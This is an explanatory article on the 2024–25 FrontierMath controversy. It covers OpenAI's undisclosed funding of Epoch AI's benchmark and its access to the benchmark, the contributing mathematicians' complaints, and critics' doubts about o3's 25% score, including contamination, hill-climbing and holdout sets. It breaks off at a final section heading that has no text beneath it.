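# How FrontierMath contributors and outside critics reacted to OpenAI's undisclosed access to the benchmark

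## What FrontierMath was, and what OpenAI had been given

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, uses to measure how well AI systems do advanced mathematics. Epoch announced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Over the next five weeks, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and held the solutions to most of them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Their complaints about Epoch and outside critics' doubts about the 25% figure both depend on exactly what OpenAI had and when others learned of it.

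### The benchmark

Researchers compare AI models by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. By late 2024 the usual mathematics benchmarks had become too easy for the best models, which scored over 90% on two of the most popular, GSM-8K and MATH. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presented a much harder set, which Epoch had developed with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The problems range from number theory that needs heavy computation to abstract questions in algebraic geometry, and each typically takes a specialist hours or days. One published sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure.

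Epoch required every problem to be new and unpublished to avoid contamination, which is the exposure of a model to test problems or answers during training. If the training data includes a web page with an exercise and its worked answer, the model may later answer correctly from memory, and its score won't show how well it would do on a new exercise. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper by Adamczewski and Bloom on a later Epoch benchmark, describes the usual case as a model reproducing a solution instead of deriving it. Developers train on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so publishing a problem is enough to put it at risk. Epoch released five sample problems with their solutions and kept the rest secret.

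Grading is automatic. Under the procedure in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model reads a problem, reasons about it, can run Python programs, and submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. A correct answer earns a point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. Besiroglu and his co-authors called the problems "guessproof", meaning that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. One public problem, as Epoch then worded it, had the answer 281718171540, which several models gave. Nobody has to read a proof, which makes the test cheap to run and its results hard to dispute. Because only the final answer is graded, the solutions are unusually sensitive, since a model that had memorised the answers would score full marks.

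The original problems were divided into three tiers of difficulty. About 25% were in Tier 1, at roughly undergraduate or olympiad level. About 50% were in Tier 2, and the remaining 25% were in Tier 3, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as exploratory problems suitable for an advanced graduate student. Epoch added a research-level Tier 4 in 2025. Much of the early publicity drew on the hardest problems. Epoch showed some of the research-level problems to Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, who called them "extremely challenging". Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, thought the ones he saw were at a different level from IMO questions. However, a model could in principle score about 25% by solving only Tier 1 problems.

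The problems also contained more mistakes than Epoch AI first thought. Reviewers who rechecked a random sample in 2024 found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it corrected 135 problems and deleted 12, together 42% of the set. The o3 result of December 2024 came from a version from before these changes.

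### How the connection became public

Epoch announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024 alongside a paper on arXiv, a preprint server where authors can post revised versions at any time. The paper's first four versions did not acknowledge any support from OpenAI. Epoch had tested six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and none had solved more than 2% of the secret problems.

OpenAI unveiled o3 in a livestream on 20 December. According to a machine transcript on the site Coconote, the presenters said that every other available model scored below 2% and that o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test time settings". The phrase refers to test-time compute, the computing power a model uses to reason about a problem when asked, and OpenAI had evidently allowed o3 a lot of it. The exact figures on the company's chart were 2.0% and 25.2%. OpenAI had run the test itself. Epoch AI's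 *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that Epoch took no part in the run and that the problems were the 180 in the version of 26 November 2024. Some of the first commentators assumed that those problems were secret. The blogger Zvi, in *o3 oh my*, reproduced a thread that listed FrontierMath among the test sets that were "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated".

On the same day, Epoch posted version 5 of its paper, which added one sentence: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The sentence doesn't mention money, ownership or access to the problems, and "support" could as easily have meant technical advice or free use of OpenAI's models. Some critics later treated it as an admission that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. They were right about the funding, but the proof came from Epoch's staff in January. The sentence was not proper disclosure either.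 Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that in December Epoch announced the partnership without explaining who owned the problems or who could see them.

The acknowledgement attracted little notice for four weeks. Then, on 18 January 2025, a contractor for Epoch who used the name "meemi" wrote on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and complained that Epoch had not told the contributing mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied with an apology and confirmed that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote more bluntly on Reddit that OpenAI had funded the work and had the dataset, and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% claim. The economist Paul Romer quoted Glazer's comment soon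 afterwards in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

Meyer (2025) then brought the news to a wider public in Fortune on 21 January, with *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Epoch had published its clarification by 24 January, according to the dated notes that bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user, kept as the story developed.

### The terms of the agreement

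Epoch says it approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, had paid for an earlier pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which formed the core of the benchmark. It owns all 300 and has their statements and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch agreed to withhold. OpenAI also commissioned the harder problems that became Tier 4.

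Epoch kept the right to test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, so OpenAI could not suppress a rival's good score or its own poor one. But Epoch cannot share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI could run the problems on its own models whenever it liked, while a rival such as Google had to wait for Epoch to test its model. As of 2026, Epoch still describes OpenAI as having exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark.

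Accounts of the secrecy clause differ slightly. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch had signed an agreement not to reveal OpenAI's financial support until the o3 announcement. Epoch says the contract set no such date but required OpenAI's permission to disclose the support, which Epoch requested before the November launch and received only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch also says the contract never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, whereas Besiroglu had said on LessWrong that the contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. Both statements can be true if Epoch was free to mention an AI company but not to name OpenAI, and in that case Epoch was partly responsible for many contributors not being told.

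Besiroglu wrote on LessWrong that Epoch had "a verbal agreement" with OpenAI that the company would not use the material to train its models. The clarification does not mention this agreement, and Epoch has published no written version of it. If OpenAI kept the agreement, the copies that Epoch supplied did not contaminate its training data.

Besiroglu's wording does not rule out hill-climbing, which means running a test repeatedly during development and keeping the changes that raise the score, without training on the test itself. An engineer might build ten variants of a model, test them all on the same problems, keep the best one, and repeat the process from there. After enough rounds, the engineer has picked a model partly because it happens to suit those particular problems, so its score on them will overstate its ability on others. Hill-climbing is only practical for a developer that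 can run the test at will, as OpenAI could. OpenAI later denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development.

### The holdout set

A holdout set is the part of a test that the examiner withholds from the people whose work is being tested. If a teacher hands out a hundred practice questions with answers and withholds another twenty, a pupil who does well on the hundred and badly on the twenty has probably memorised answers. Epoch offered the same kind of check on OpenAI, but its description of the set changed several times within days.

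| When | Who | Account of the holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| By 19 January 2025 | Besiroglu on LessWrong, quoted by Meyer | OpenAI has not seen the set, which "enables" Epoch to verify results independently |
| 19 January | Glazer, as noted by bruce | The set does not exist yet, and Epoch is developing it |
| By 24 January | The clarification from Epoch AI | Epoch is finalising 50 problems; OpenAI will own them and receive the statements, but not the solutions |
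| Undated, later added to the 2024 announcement | The conflict-of-interest statement in Besiroglu and colleagues | Epoch withholds 50 solutions, chosen at random, from a forthcoming version of the benchmark |

Besiroglu's use of the present tense gave readers the impression that a safeguard already existed, but Glazer's correction showed that it did not. Glazer said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. The clarification then made the safeguard narrower than the word "unseen" had suggested, because OpenAI would see all 50 questions, though not the solutions. Withholding the solutions stops a developer from training on Epoch's answers or checking its own attempts against them, but the developer could still hire mathematicians to solve the problems or train on similar ones.

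The random choice also matters because 50 problems picked by hand might have been easier or harder than the rest, which would have made a gap between the two scores difficult to interpret. But the set is still small. A model with a true success rate of 25% would score between about 13% and 37% on 50 problems in roughly 19 runs out of 20, so only a large gap would be strong evidence of a real difference.

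The conflict-of-interest statement also shows that none of the 180 problems on which OpenAI tested o3 in December was in the holdout set. Those problems date from November 2024. The 50 withheld solutions all belong to a 2025 version, which was still unfinished when Epoch wrote the statement and is dated "XX-XX-25" there. OpenAI has the statements and solutions of everything earlier.

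## What the contributing mathematicians said, and what they would have done differently

In early December 2024, Epoch sent OpenAI about 200 of the 300 problems that OpenAI had commissioned. Tamay Besiroglu gave that figure in a statement to the blogger Zvi, which appears in *AI #100* (thezvi, 2025). Some of the mathematicians who worked on FrontierMath knew that an AI company was paying for it, and at least one had guessed that the company was OpenAI. Others did not know that an AI company was involved. A contributor who suspected the truth and carried on has less reason to complain than one who thought that only Epoch would hold the problems.

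### What Epoch told them

Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and followed strict rules for handling the problems. According to meemi, the Epoch contractor whose LessWrong post started the dispute, contributors could not discuss problems by email or use Overleaf (an online editor for mathematical papers) or Colab (Google's online programming tool). Epoch said the rules kept the questions confidential. These restrictions gave contributors good reason to suppose that no AI company had a copy of the problems.

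Meemi believed that most contractors expected the questions and answers to stay private and only Epoch to run the test. This was an impression, not a survey result, and the wording came from a Hacker News commenter who did not work for Epoch. Press coverage gave a similar impression. In November 2024, the technology site Ars Technica reported that the problems remained unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

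Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some contributors about "lab funding", meaning money from an AI developer, but had not named the lab. Others heard nothing about the funding, and meemi believed that some of these were named as authors on the FrontierMath paper. According to meemi, around 100 mathematicians were involved (the paper says more than 60), but meemi did not know how many of them were aware of the funding, or what Epoch would have told a contributor who asked who was paying.

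Epoch AI later confirmed meemi's main point, acknowledging that many contributors had been unaware of OpenAI's sponsorship. meemi publicly corrected one detail. meemi had implied that Epoch added its acknowledgement of OpenAI to the paper after the o3 livestream, but the new version went up about seven hours before it.

### The contributors' own accounts

Carina Hong, a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, gathered testimony from the most contributors. She reported on X that six mathematicians who had contributed substantially to FrontierMath did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access to it, and that most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

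Hong's report is second-hand evidence. The six mathematicians are at most a tenth of the contributors, and nothing suggests that they were a random sample. Those who were annoyed had more reason to talk to her than those who didn't care. Being unsure about contributing is also weaker than refusing. Still, her report shows that even some people who had done a lot of the work didn't know about OpenAI's access, and it fits what Epoch later admitted. It isn't enough to estimate what share of the contributors would have stayed away.

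Lionel Levine, another contributor, wrote on LessWrong that it had been clear to him from the beginning, "reading between the lines", that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. Levine also does research on AI safety, particularly on how AI systems tend to behave rather than what they can do. He judged that FrontierMath did less for safety, relative to how much it might speed up AI, than his other research. He drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it. He later thought he had been right to stay, because he had learned from working on something with a direct impact, though he could not say whether that impact was good or bad. The experience also persuaded him that benchmarks are influential, and he began thinking about benchmarks for his own field.

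Levine came close to leaving when he only suspected who the sponsor was, so firm knowledge could plausibly have led someone else to leave. But he stayed, even though he disliked what his suspicion implied. He was also better placed than most to guess, since a number theorist with no interest in the AI industry might never have wondered who was paying. And a contributor could guess the sponsor without knowing that it would have access other developers lacked, which Hong's six had not known.

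A third contributor joined the LessWrong discussion after Besiroglu mentioned OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the problems. Mikhail Samin, one of the critics in the thread, told Epoch to get the promise in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. The contributor did not find the idea of a written promise after the fact very reassuring. They asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept to it, and said that in their experience people often fail to notice that they are training on a particular piece of data. Other commenters replied that a written promise would still be worth having, because a company that broke it would face a greater legal risk if a whistleblower came forward. The contributor did not say whether they would have turned the work down.

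Not all contributors objected. Zvi noted that the mathematician Daniel Litt had a positive experience and did not feel misled. Litt wrote one question, so he had less at stake than someone who had spent months on the set. His view doesn't contradict Hong's report, since a person can be uninformed without feeling wronged.

No mathematician in these accounts says outright that they would have refused. meemi went further, writing that it was "definitely true" that some contributors would have declined if they had known an AI company was the sponsor. That is very likely with 60 to 100 people involved, but it is an inference about other people, and a stronger claim than the one Hong attributed to most of the six mathematicians she cited.

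### Why the sponsor mattered

The objections to OpenAI's role were of different kinds, and a mathematician could hold one without the others.

Levine's concern was about AI capabilities. Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI will not do work that helps developers build more powerful systems sooner, and a hard test can help developers do that if they repeatedly adjust their models to score higher on it. In a LessWrong comment that Zvi reproduced, a user called plex argued that giving OpenAI access betrayed contributors who had expected the benchmark to stay outside the research process and serve only as a check for dangerous advances.

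That charge assumes that contributors saw FrontierMath as a safety project. Epoch had presented it as a way to measure mathematical ability, and anyone who writes questions for a prominent AI test should expect companies to aim for a high score. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians itself, so a few refusals would have delayed it only slightly. That holds only if the same people would have worked for OpenAI directly, and some might not have. The objection is strongest for contributors like Levine, who were already weighing the effects of their work on AI development.

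Other people objected to OpenAI in particular. Samin wrote that some of the mathematicians distrusted the company, and he listed reasons for distrust, including the secret agreements that had stopped former employees from criticising it. They might have been happy to write problems for a different AI developer. The evidence for this distrust is thin, though, because it rests on Samin's word and he named nobody.

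Hong's six contributors also had grounds to complain about fairness. A mathematician might be glad to help measure every company's models but not want to give one company an advantage over the rest. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety confirmed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was among the rivals that could not get the problems. The fairness objection doesn't depend on any view about AI risk, so it could appeal to contributors with no interest in the safety debate.

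meemi also pointed out that many people will accept lower pay from a nonprofit funded mostly by charitable grants than from OpenAI. Epoch looked like such a nonprofit. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists grants of $6.9 million in April 2023 and $4.1 million in April 2024 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation then known as Open Philanthropy. Job advertisements that Epoch posted in 2024, apparently for FrontierMath, offered between $300 and $1,000 per problem depending on quality, plus $2,000 a month for full-time contributors. $300 is low pay for a problem that takes a specialist days to solve, and presumably longer to invent and check.

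If some mathematicians did work for Epoch at a discount, it isn't clear who benefited. Epoch now says it tries to charge companies at least what industry consultants would, to avoid accidentally subsidising them, and spends any profit on its own public research. Under that policy, the savings would go to Epoch's other work and not to OpenAI. Epoch has not published the price of the FrontierMath contract, so it is unclear whether it applied the policy there. meemi considered the pay a relatively minor issue, and no contributor seems to have raised it on their own behalf.

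### Epoch's apology and explanation

In his reply on LessWrong, Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the freedom to inform contributors and made it a condition of the deal. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work," he wrote. He called it a mistake to tell only some of them about the lab funding, and he accepted that getting permission to name OpenAI only around the o3 launch "wasn't good enough". A few days later, in his statement to Zvi, he conceded that Epoch's silence had created a misleading impression of the benchmark's independence.

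Besiroglu's explanation was less satisfactory than his apology. He blamed the contract for the lack of disclosure, but Epoch AI soon conceded that it could have mentioned an AI company without naming OpenAI. His apology supports Epoch's later account, because Epoch could hardly have told some mathematicians about lab funding if the contract forbade it.

Epoch could have given every contributor the warning that it gave to a few. That warning would have been enough for a mathematician who would not work for any AI company, or who would have asked one for more money. It would have been less useful to someone who objected only to OpenAI, or only to one company holding the answers. That person would have had to ask further questions, which Epoch could not answer under the contract it had chosen to sign.

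According to meemi's post and the notes kept by bruce, Epoch did not write to the contributors in the four weeks after 20 December. The contract does not explain this either, because OpenAI had by then agreed to let Epoch disclose its support. Besiroglu thanked the company publicly on Twitter on 20 December. Epoch has not said that OpenAI was still preventing it from telling the contributors.

One LessWrong commenter suspected that Epoch's silence was deliberate. The commenter reasoned that some mathematicians would have turned down any AI company, and many more would have turned down OpenAI, so Epoch had a motive to say nothing. The commenter later conceded that Epoch's staff might not have explicitly agreed to stay silent, but still thought they would have told the contributors unless they were reluctant to.

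meemi, who had made the original complaint, was more charitable. Epoch had roughly 20 employees, and several of them worked on FrontierMath. The people who recruited mathematicians may not have attended the meetings with OpenAI or thought about what the agreement implied, while the people who knew the terms may have forgotten that somebody had to tell the contributors. An Epoch employee who was working on a different benchmark gave this some support by mentioning in the same discussion that they had taken no part in the FrontierMath negotiations.

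The uneven disclosure fits meemi's explanation better than a plan to deceive. An organisation trying to hide industry money from its contributors would not have told some of them. But disorganisation is a poor excuse for the weeks of delay after 20 December, when the senior staff who had just announced the partnership could have emailed everyone. The record does not show whether they avoided doing so because they expected an angry response or simply didn't think of it. Zvi put more of the blame on OpenAI. He supposed that it imposes confidentiality on all its data suppliers out of habit and that Epoch was unwilling to push back hard enough. Besiroglu's admission about the negotiations is consistent with that.

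### What Epoch changed

In its January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI said that it was contacting the contributing mathematicians individually to answer their questions. It promised to tell future contributors who was funding a project and which companies would have access to the data before they agreed to take part, and to publish the same information without being asked. Besiroglu told Zvi that about 30 of the 300 problems were unfinished, so the promise could still help some of the people writing the original set, but it came too late for those who had written the 200 problems OpenAI already had.

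Epoch has kept the public part of the promise. It now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on its FrontierMath web pages, with a link to a conflict-of-interest statement. On its funders page, Epoch commits to disclosing all industry sponsorship and data access agreements, and it names OpenAI as a client for the original benchmark and for two further projects in 2026, including an audit of the FrontierMath data. It also warns that many of its projects, such as its partnership with OpenAI, may help to advance AI. A mathematician with Levine's worries could read this warning before signing anything. The funders page gives amounts for most donations but not for OpenAI's payments. When LessWrong users asked about the sum in January 2025, the best answer they got was another user's rough estimate of $400,000 to $2 million.

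The first big test of the new policy was Tier 4, which OpenAI had also commissioned. Epoch recruited mathematicians for it in 2025 and brought 30 of them together for a weekend in May to finish the last problems. Scientific American reported that they worked in groups of six and earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, could not solve. That was more than seven times the top rate advertised in 2024, although the problems were harder. The secrecy was as strict as before. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement and could discuss the work only on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in case an AI model scanned their emails and learned the problems from them.

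These rules still made sense with OpenAI as the owner, because they protected the problems from every other developer and from accidental leaks. But recruits could now find out where the problems were going. In a clarification public since January, Epoch had said that OpenAI commissioned the harder set. Epoch had also promised to tell contributors beforehand, and if it kept its word, all 30 knew about OpenAI's sponsorship and access before they started.

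Epoch AI had no trouble filling Tier 4. It lists 43 problems after deleting seven faulty ones in June 2026, so mathematicians had supplied about 50. Many capable people were willing to write problems for OpenAI when the connection was public, which suggests that disclosing it in 2024 would have hurt Epoch less than it may have feared. But this is limited evidence about the original contributors, because anyone who objected to OpenAI could stay away from Tier 4, and those who took part earned far more per problem. Epoch did not give Hong's six mathematicians the information they needed to make that choice in 2024, though they might have decided to contribute anyway.

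## Why critics said the 25% result was not independent, and how OpenAI and others replied

Outside critics questioned whether o3's 25% score was believable, which was a separate issue from the contributors' grievance, since that would stand even if o3 had earned its score. A test result is independent when someone with no stake in it runs the test, or at least checks the result, and in January 2025 nobody outside OpenAI had done either. The critics suggested several ways the 25% might be misleading, ranging from problems that would make it worthless to ones that would lower it by only a few points.

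### Training on the answers

The most damaging possibility was that OpenAI had trained o3 on FrontierMath's solutions. OpenAI held most of them, and the only known barrier to training on them was a verbal promise. One Hacker News commenter wrote that companies routinely break even written agreements when they stand to gain more than they lose. In December, the same commenter had been so surprised by o3's results that they wondered whether OpenAI was secretly passing questions to human workers. On 21 January, Meyer reported that OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about whether it had used its access when training o3.

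Nat McAleese of OpenAI replied within days, in posts on X that bruce copied. He said that OpenAI had not trained on FrontierMath data, on data derived from or inspired by it, or on anything targeting the benchmark. He was "extremely confident" of this because the company had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data. He added that staff had looked at o3's FrontierMath results only after choosing the checkpoint (a saved version of a model) for the announcement.

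McAleese's denial was much more specific than the verbal promise. It also addressed a question from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who had asked in Fortune whether OpenAI had used data augmentation, which means generating new training examples from existing ones. A model trained on a hundred reworded versions of a problem has an unfair advantage even if it never sees the original. McAleese, however, worked for OpenAI and gave no dates or records that an outsider could check.

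The dates partly support him. meemi pointed out that work on writing the problems began only around September, which left very little time before the o3 announcement on 20 December. According to Epoch, OpenAI tested o3 on a version from 26 November, and Epoch sent it about 200 problems in early December. Unless OpenAI had received earlier batches, it had the problems for less than three weeks before the announcement. That is too short for them to have played a large part in building o3. But a company with OpenAI's computers could have trained a finished model on 200 worked solutions in a matter of days, and the evidence that OpenAI didn't is McAleese's word.

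Several critics thought this kind of cheating was unlikely. 7vik, who had helped meemi with the original post, argued on LessWrong that FrontierMath was too valuable a test for OpenAI to waste by having a model memorise it. Another commenter thought OpenAI would be foolish to fake progress when it could make real progress. Glazer would not vouch for the score on Epoch's behalf until Epoch had tested o3, but his personal opinion was that the score was "legit" and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results.

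### Romer's argument that a lie could pay

Romer thought Glazer's remark about incentives was naive. In his reconstruction, Glazer was reasoning like an academic. Lies usually come out, and a scientist who has faked a result loses their career, so lying is against a scientist's interests. Romer accepts this for science, or at least for science as it used to be, but not for technology companies competing for a market that only one can win. There, he argues, a lie only has to work until the company's lead is too big for anyone to close. When the truth comes out, customers may want to leave, but they have no rival to switch to, so the exposure does the company no harm.

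The argument depends on a brief lead becoming permanent, which seemed unlikely in the AI industry of early 2025. The newsletter in which Meyer covered the dispute also reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a much cheaper model that seemed to match o1, OpenAI's reasoning model before o3. A false score would also have been risky, because OpenAI planned to release o3 within months and Epoch could then test it.

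But Romer is right that OpenAI had some incentive to lie, although that isn't evidence that it did. The Decoder noted in its report that benchmark results play a crucial role in attracting attention and investment. A high score in December could attract both before anyone was able to check it.

Romer also criticized the planned test on holdout problems. Glazer had written on Reddit that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to these problems and that the test would be "airtight", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model*. Days later, Epoch AI said that OpenAI would own the problems and receive their statements. Romer called the holdout set an illusion because OpenAI could find mathematicians to solve the problems, just as Epoch could, and could pay the people who wrote them. He compared OpenAI to a rich pupil named Sam who gets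 every possible exam question in advance, along with plenty of help preparing answers, while the other children first see the questions on the day of the exam.

OpenAI could have afforded to hire specialists to solve all 50 problems. If each problem took five days, the work would take 250 working days, about a year of one person's time. But this would have been deliberate fraud, and any mathematician involved could have exposed it. Epoch's own solutions could end up in a model's training data through carelessness alone, and withholding them prevents that.

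Romer also assumed that OpenAI would receive the statements before the test. Epoch didn't specify in its clarification when it would hand them over. If Epoch had tested o3 first, Glazer's promise could have held, though only for the first OpenAI model that Epoch tested. Romer was certain that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3, but he was wrong, because Epoch ran its own test once the model was public.

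### Tuning the model without training on the problems

A promise not to train on the problems does not rule out other uses, such as hill-climbing (repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score on them). The LessWrong user ozziegooen thought this could achieve much the same as training, and a Hacker News commenter warned that a company can game a test without training on it.

Reporting only the best of several scores can inflate a result through luck. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI tests ten equally good versions of a model on 180 problems, and that each version's true success rate is 20%. Chance would typically move each score by about 3 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.2 × 0.8 / 180)). If the scores were independent, the highest of the ten would on average be about 1.54 standard errors, or 4.6 points, above the true rate, so OpenAI would report nearly 25%. The actual inflation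 would probably be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems, so their scores differ less.

Picking the best of several versions does very little for a weak model. With a true rate of 2%, the best of ten versions would score only about 4%. The chance that such a model would get 45 of the 180 problems right by luck is below 1 in 10³⁰, so no realistic number of attempts could turn 2% into 25%, though training on the answers could. The effect of repeated tuning is harder to bound, because each round starts from the previous winner and small adaptations to these particular problems can accumulate. Some of the gain from tuning would also be real improvement, and an outsider who saw only the final score could not tell how much.

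plex, the LessWrong user who thought that Epoch had betrayed its contributors, was more worried about the real gains. In plex's view, a company learns most by running a test on many small models and using the scores to choose between designs. A single score for each finished model would help it far less. That is plausible for most benchmarks but doubtful for FrontierMath in 2024. The best earlier models solved three or four problems in 180, so small experimental models would have scored close to zero, and the differences between them would have been mostly noise. The problems become a useful guide only once a company's models can solve a fair share of them, as o3 could.

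7vik suggested a subtler use, explicitly as a hypothesis. OpenAI has not published how o3 works, but some reasoning systems explore many lines of argument and use a second model, called a process reward model, to grade the steps. FrontierMath would be a good way to check whether such a grader works on hard mathematics, especially if OpenAI had full written arguments as well as final answers. A LessWrong commenter asked Epoch which OpenAI had, and the clarification refers only to "solutions".

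Another commenter asked why OpenAI couldn't set aside some of its own training problems for this, or hire mathematicians to write new ones. 7vik thought OpenAI's own problems would work less well but conceded that hiring mathematicians would not have taken much longer. A better grader would also improve o3's mathematics in general, so using FrontierMath this way would have given OpenAI more of an unfair advantage over its rivals than a false score.

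McAleese also denied all of this, saying that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". meemi had earlier repeated a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which means checking models during development. meemi then wrote that if McAleese's statement was true, spreading that rumour had been wrong and misleading. But meemi still expected OpenAI to use the problems on later models, because McAleese had called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks incredibly valuable, and meemi could not see why a company would value them so highly if they didn't guide development.

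The denial covers only o1 and o3, so it doesn't conflict with meemi's expectation. It also leaves a small uncertainty about o3, because McAleese said that staff chose the checkpoint before they saw any results but didn't say how they chose the test-time settings. After choosing the checkpoint, OpenAI could still have tried several computing budgets, or several ways of combining repeated attempts, and published the best result, but there is no evidence that it did.

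Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, first commented in meemi's thread that the affair didn't seem like a huge deal. He later decided it was "kind of a big deal" that the public saw FrontierMath as a test nobody could use for hill-climbing, when OpenAI could and other companies could not. He still considered the undisclosed funding relatively minor. His criticism carries some weight because it went against his employer's interest. But he was objecting to how the benchmark had been presented and did not say that OpenAI had tuned o3 on it.

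### OpenAI as its own examiner

Even if McAleese was right on every point, OpenAI had set the conditions of the test, run it and decided what to publish. 7vik called the announcement "somewhat misleading" because it did not say which tiers o3's correct answers came from. Nearly all of them could have come from Tier 1. In the discussion under bruce's notes, Lorenzo Buonanno added that success on olympiad-level problems would not have been new, since a Google DeepMind system had already come within a point of a gold medal on IMO problems.

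Glazer had partly answered this in December. He wrote on X that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers, though it probably still struggled with the hardest ones in Tier 3. A few days later he said that about 40% of the problems Epoch had seen models solve were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. The second post did not name o3, but a LessWrong commenter inferred from the first post that the second was at least partly about o3.

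If those shares applied to o3, its 45 or so correct answers would have included about 18 from Tier 1 (about 40% of that tier's problems), 22 or 23 from Tier 2 (25%) and four or five from Tier 3 (10%). It would have solved many problems beyond the easiest tier, but few of the kind that Tao and Gowers had praised. Epoch took no part in the run, so Glazer presumably got his information from OpenAI.

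On OpenAI's chart, o3's bar had two shades, and OpenAI did not say what the lighter one meant either. An early summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the darker part ended at about 7%. Its author guessed that this was the score for a single attempt, which would be the fairest comparison with earlier models. The 2% for those models came from Epoch's tests, so the jump from 2% to 25% compared Epoch's results with OpenAI's, and the two probably used very different amounts of computing power.

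OpenAI had a practical reason to run the test itself. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Epoch might not be able to afford to get the best out of a model like o3. The commenter put the cost of OpenAI's attempt at ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, at around $400,000, which is two or three researchers' salaries at Epoch. But cost doesn't explain why OpenAI published so little about how it ran the test.

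Testing by Epoch would not have kept the questions completely secret either. To test a commercial model, Epoch has to send it the questions over the internet, and the developer could in principle recover them from its logs. The Hacker News commenter whom meemi had quoted put the odds that OpenAI would not do this at 2 to 1 or better, citing privacy rules, uneasy employees and the risk of a whistleblower, but added that they had become less sure. The logs would contain the questions but not Epoch's answers, so they would give a company much less than OpenAI had.

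### Concealment and trust

Many critics saw the secrecy itself as a reason to doubt the result. Marcus told Fortune that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful" from a scientific perspective. He said OpenAI had deliberately structured it to make o3 seem closer than it was to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. He also said nobody should take OpenAI seriously unless it explained its business arrangements with Epoch and the competitive advantage they gave it. OpenAI had left out facts that would have made its result less impressive, but Marcus offered no evidence about its intentions.

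A widely quoted post on Reddit's r/singularity forum complained that Epoch had presented its work to the public as a way to evaluate the leading models when it was actually "building datasets for OpenAI". The complaint was only partly right, because Epoch could still use the problems to evaluate other companies' models.

LessWrong users disagreed about what the secrecy implied. One thought that hiding the connection was very similar to lying to the public and left few reasons to trust what OpenAI said, especially in tweets from its employees, which would include McAleese's posts on X. Another thought the o3 result was probably uncontaminated and objected only to the concealment, not to Epoch taking the money or OpenAI having the solutions. This commenter predicted that people would stop trusting Epoch because of the concealment.

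OpenAI could have kept the contract quiet out of commercial habit, so the secrecy is weak evidence about whether it trained o3 on the problems. But the secrecy did make OpenAI's assurances harder to accept, and outsiders had little else to rely on. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI employees had publicly called FrontierMath "strongly held out". Most readers would take that to mean that OpenAI did not have the answers, but on McAleese's account it meant that OpenAI had them and kept them away from the model.

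Some people defended Epoch. The user NunoSempere, who had known Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, for about ten years, commented under bruce's notes that Sevilla had arguably made a wrong decision but meant well. A LessWrong commenter replied that good intentions only affect how long people take to give in to incentives.

To protect Epoch from those incentives, one commenter in meemi's thread wanted it to disclose all money from for-profit companies, refuse every company access to its benchmarks, and sign no agreements to keep funding or access secret. They also suggested asking Epoch whether it had undisclosed funders and letting it answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply", since "can't reply" would reveal a secrecy agreement. An Epoch employee who was building a separate test of computer use guessed that the test would stay private and under Epoch's control, but would not promise this on Epoch's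 behalf.

Some press coverage went beyond what the critics had established. Windows Central's *We made a mistake in not being more transparent* said at the top that o3 "was reportedly trained" on the benchmark's problems and solutions. The article drew on Search Engine Journal, which had reported only concerns that this might have happened. Windows Central quoted nobody who claimed to know that OpenAI had done it, and it quoted Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had not.

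## What later tests showed about the o3 score

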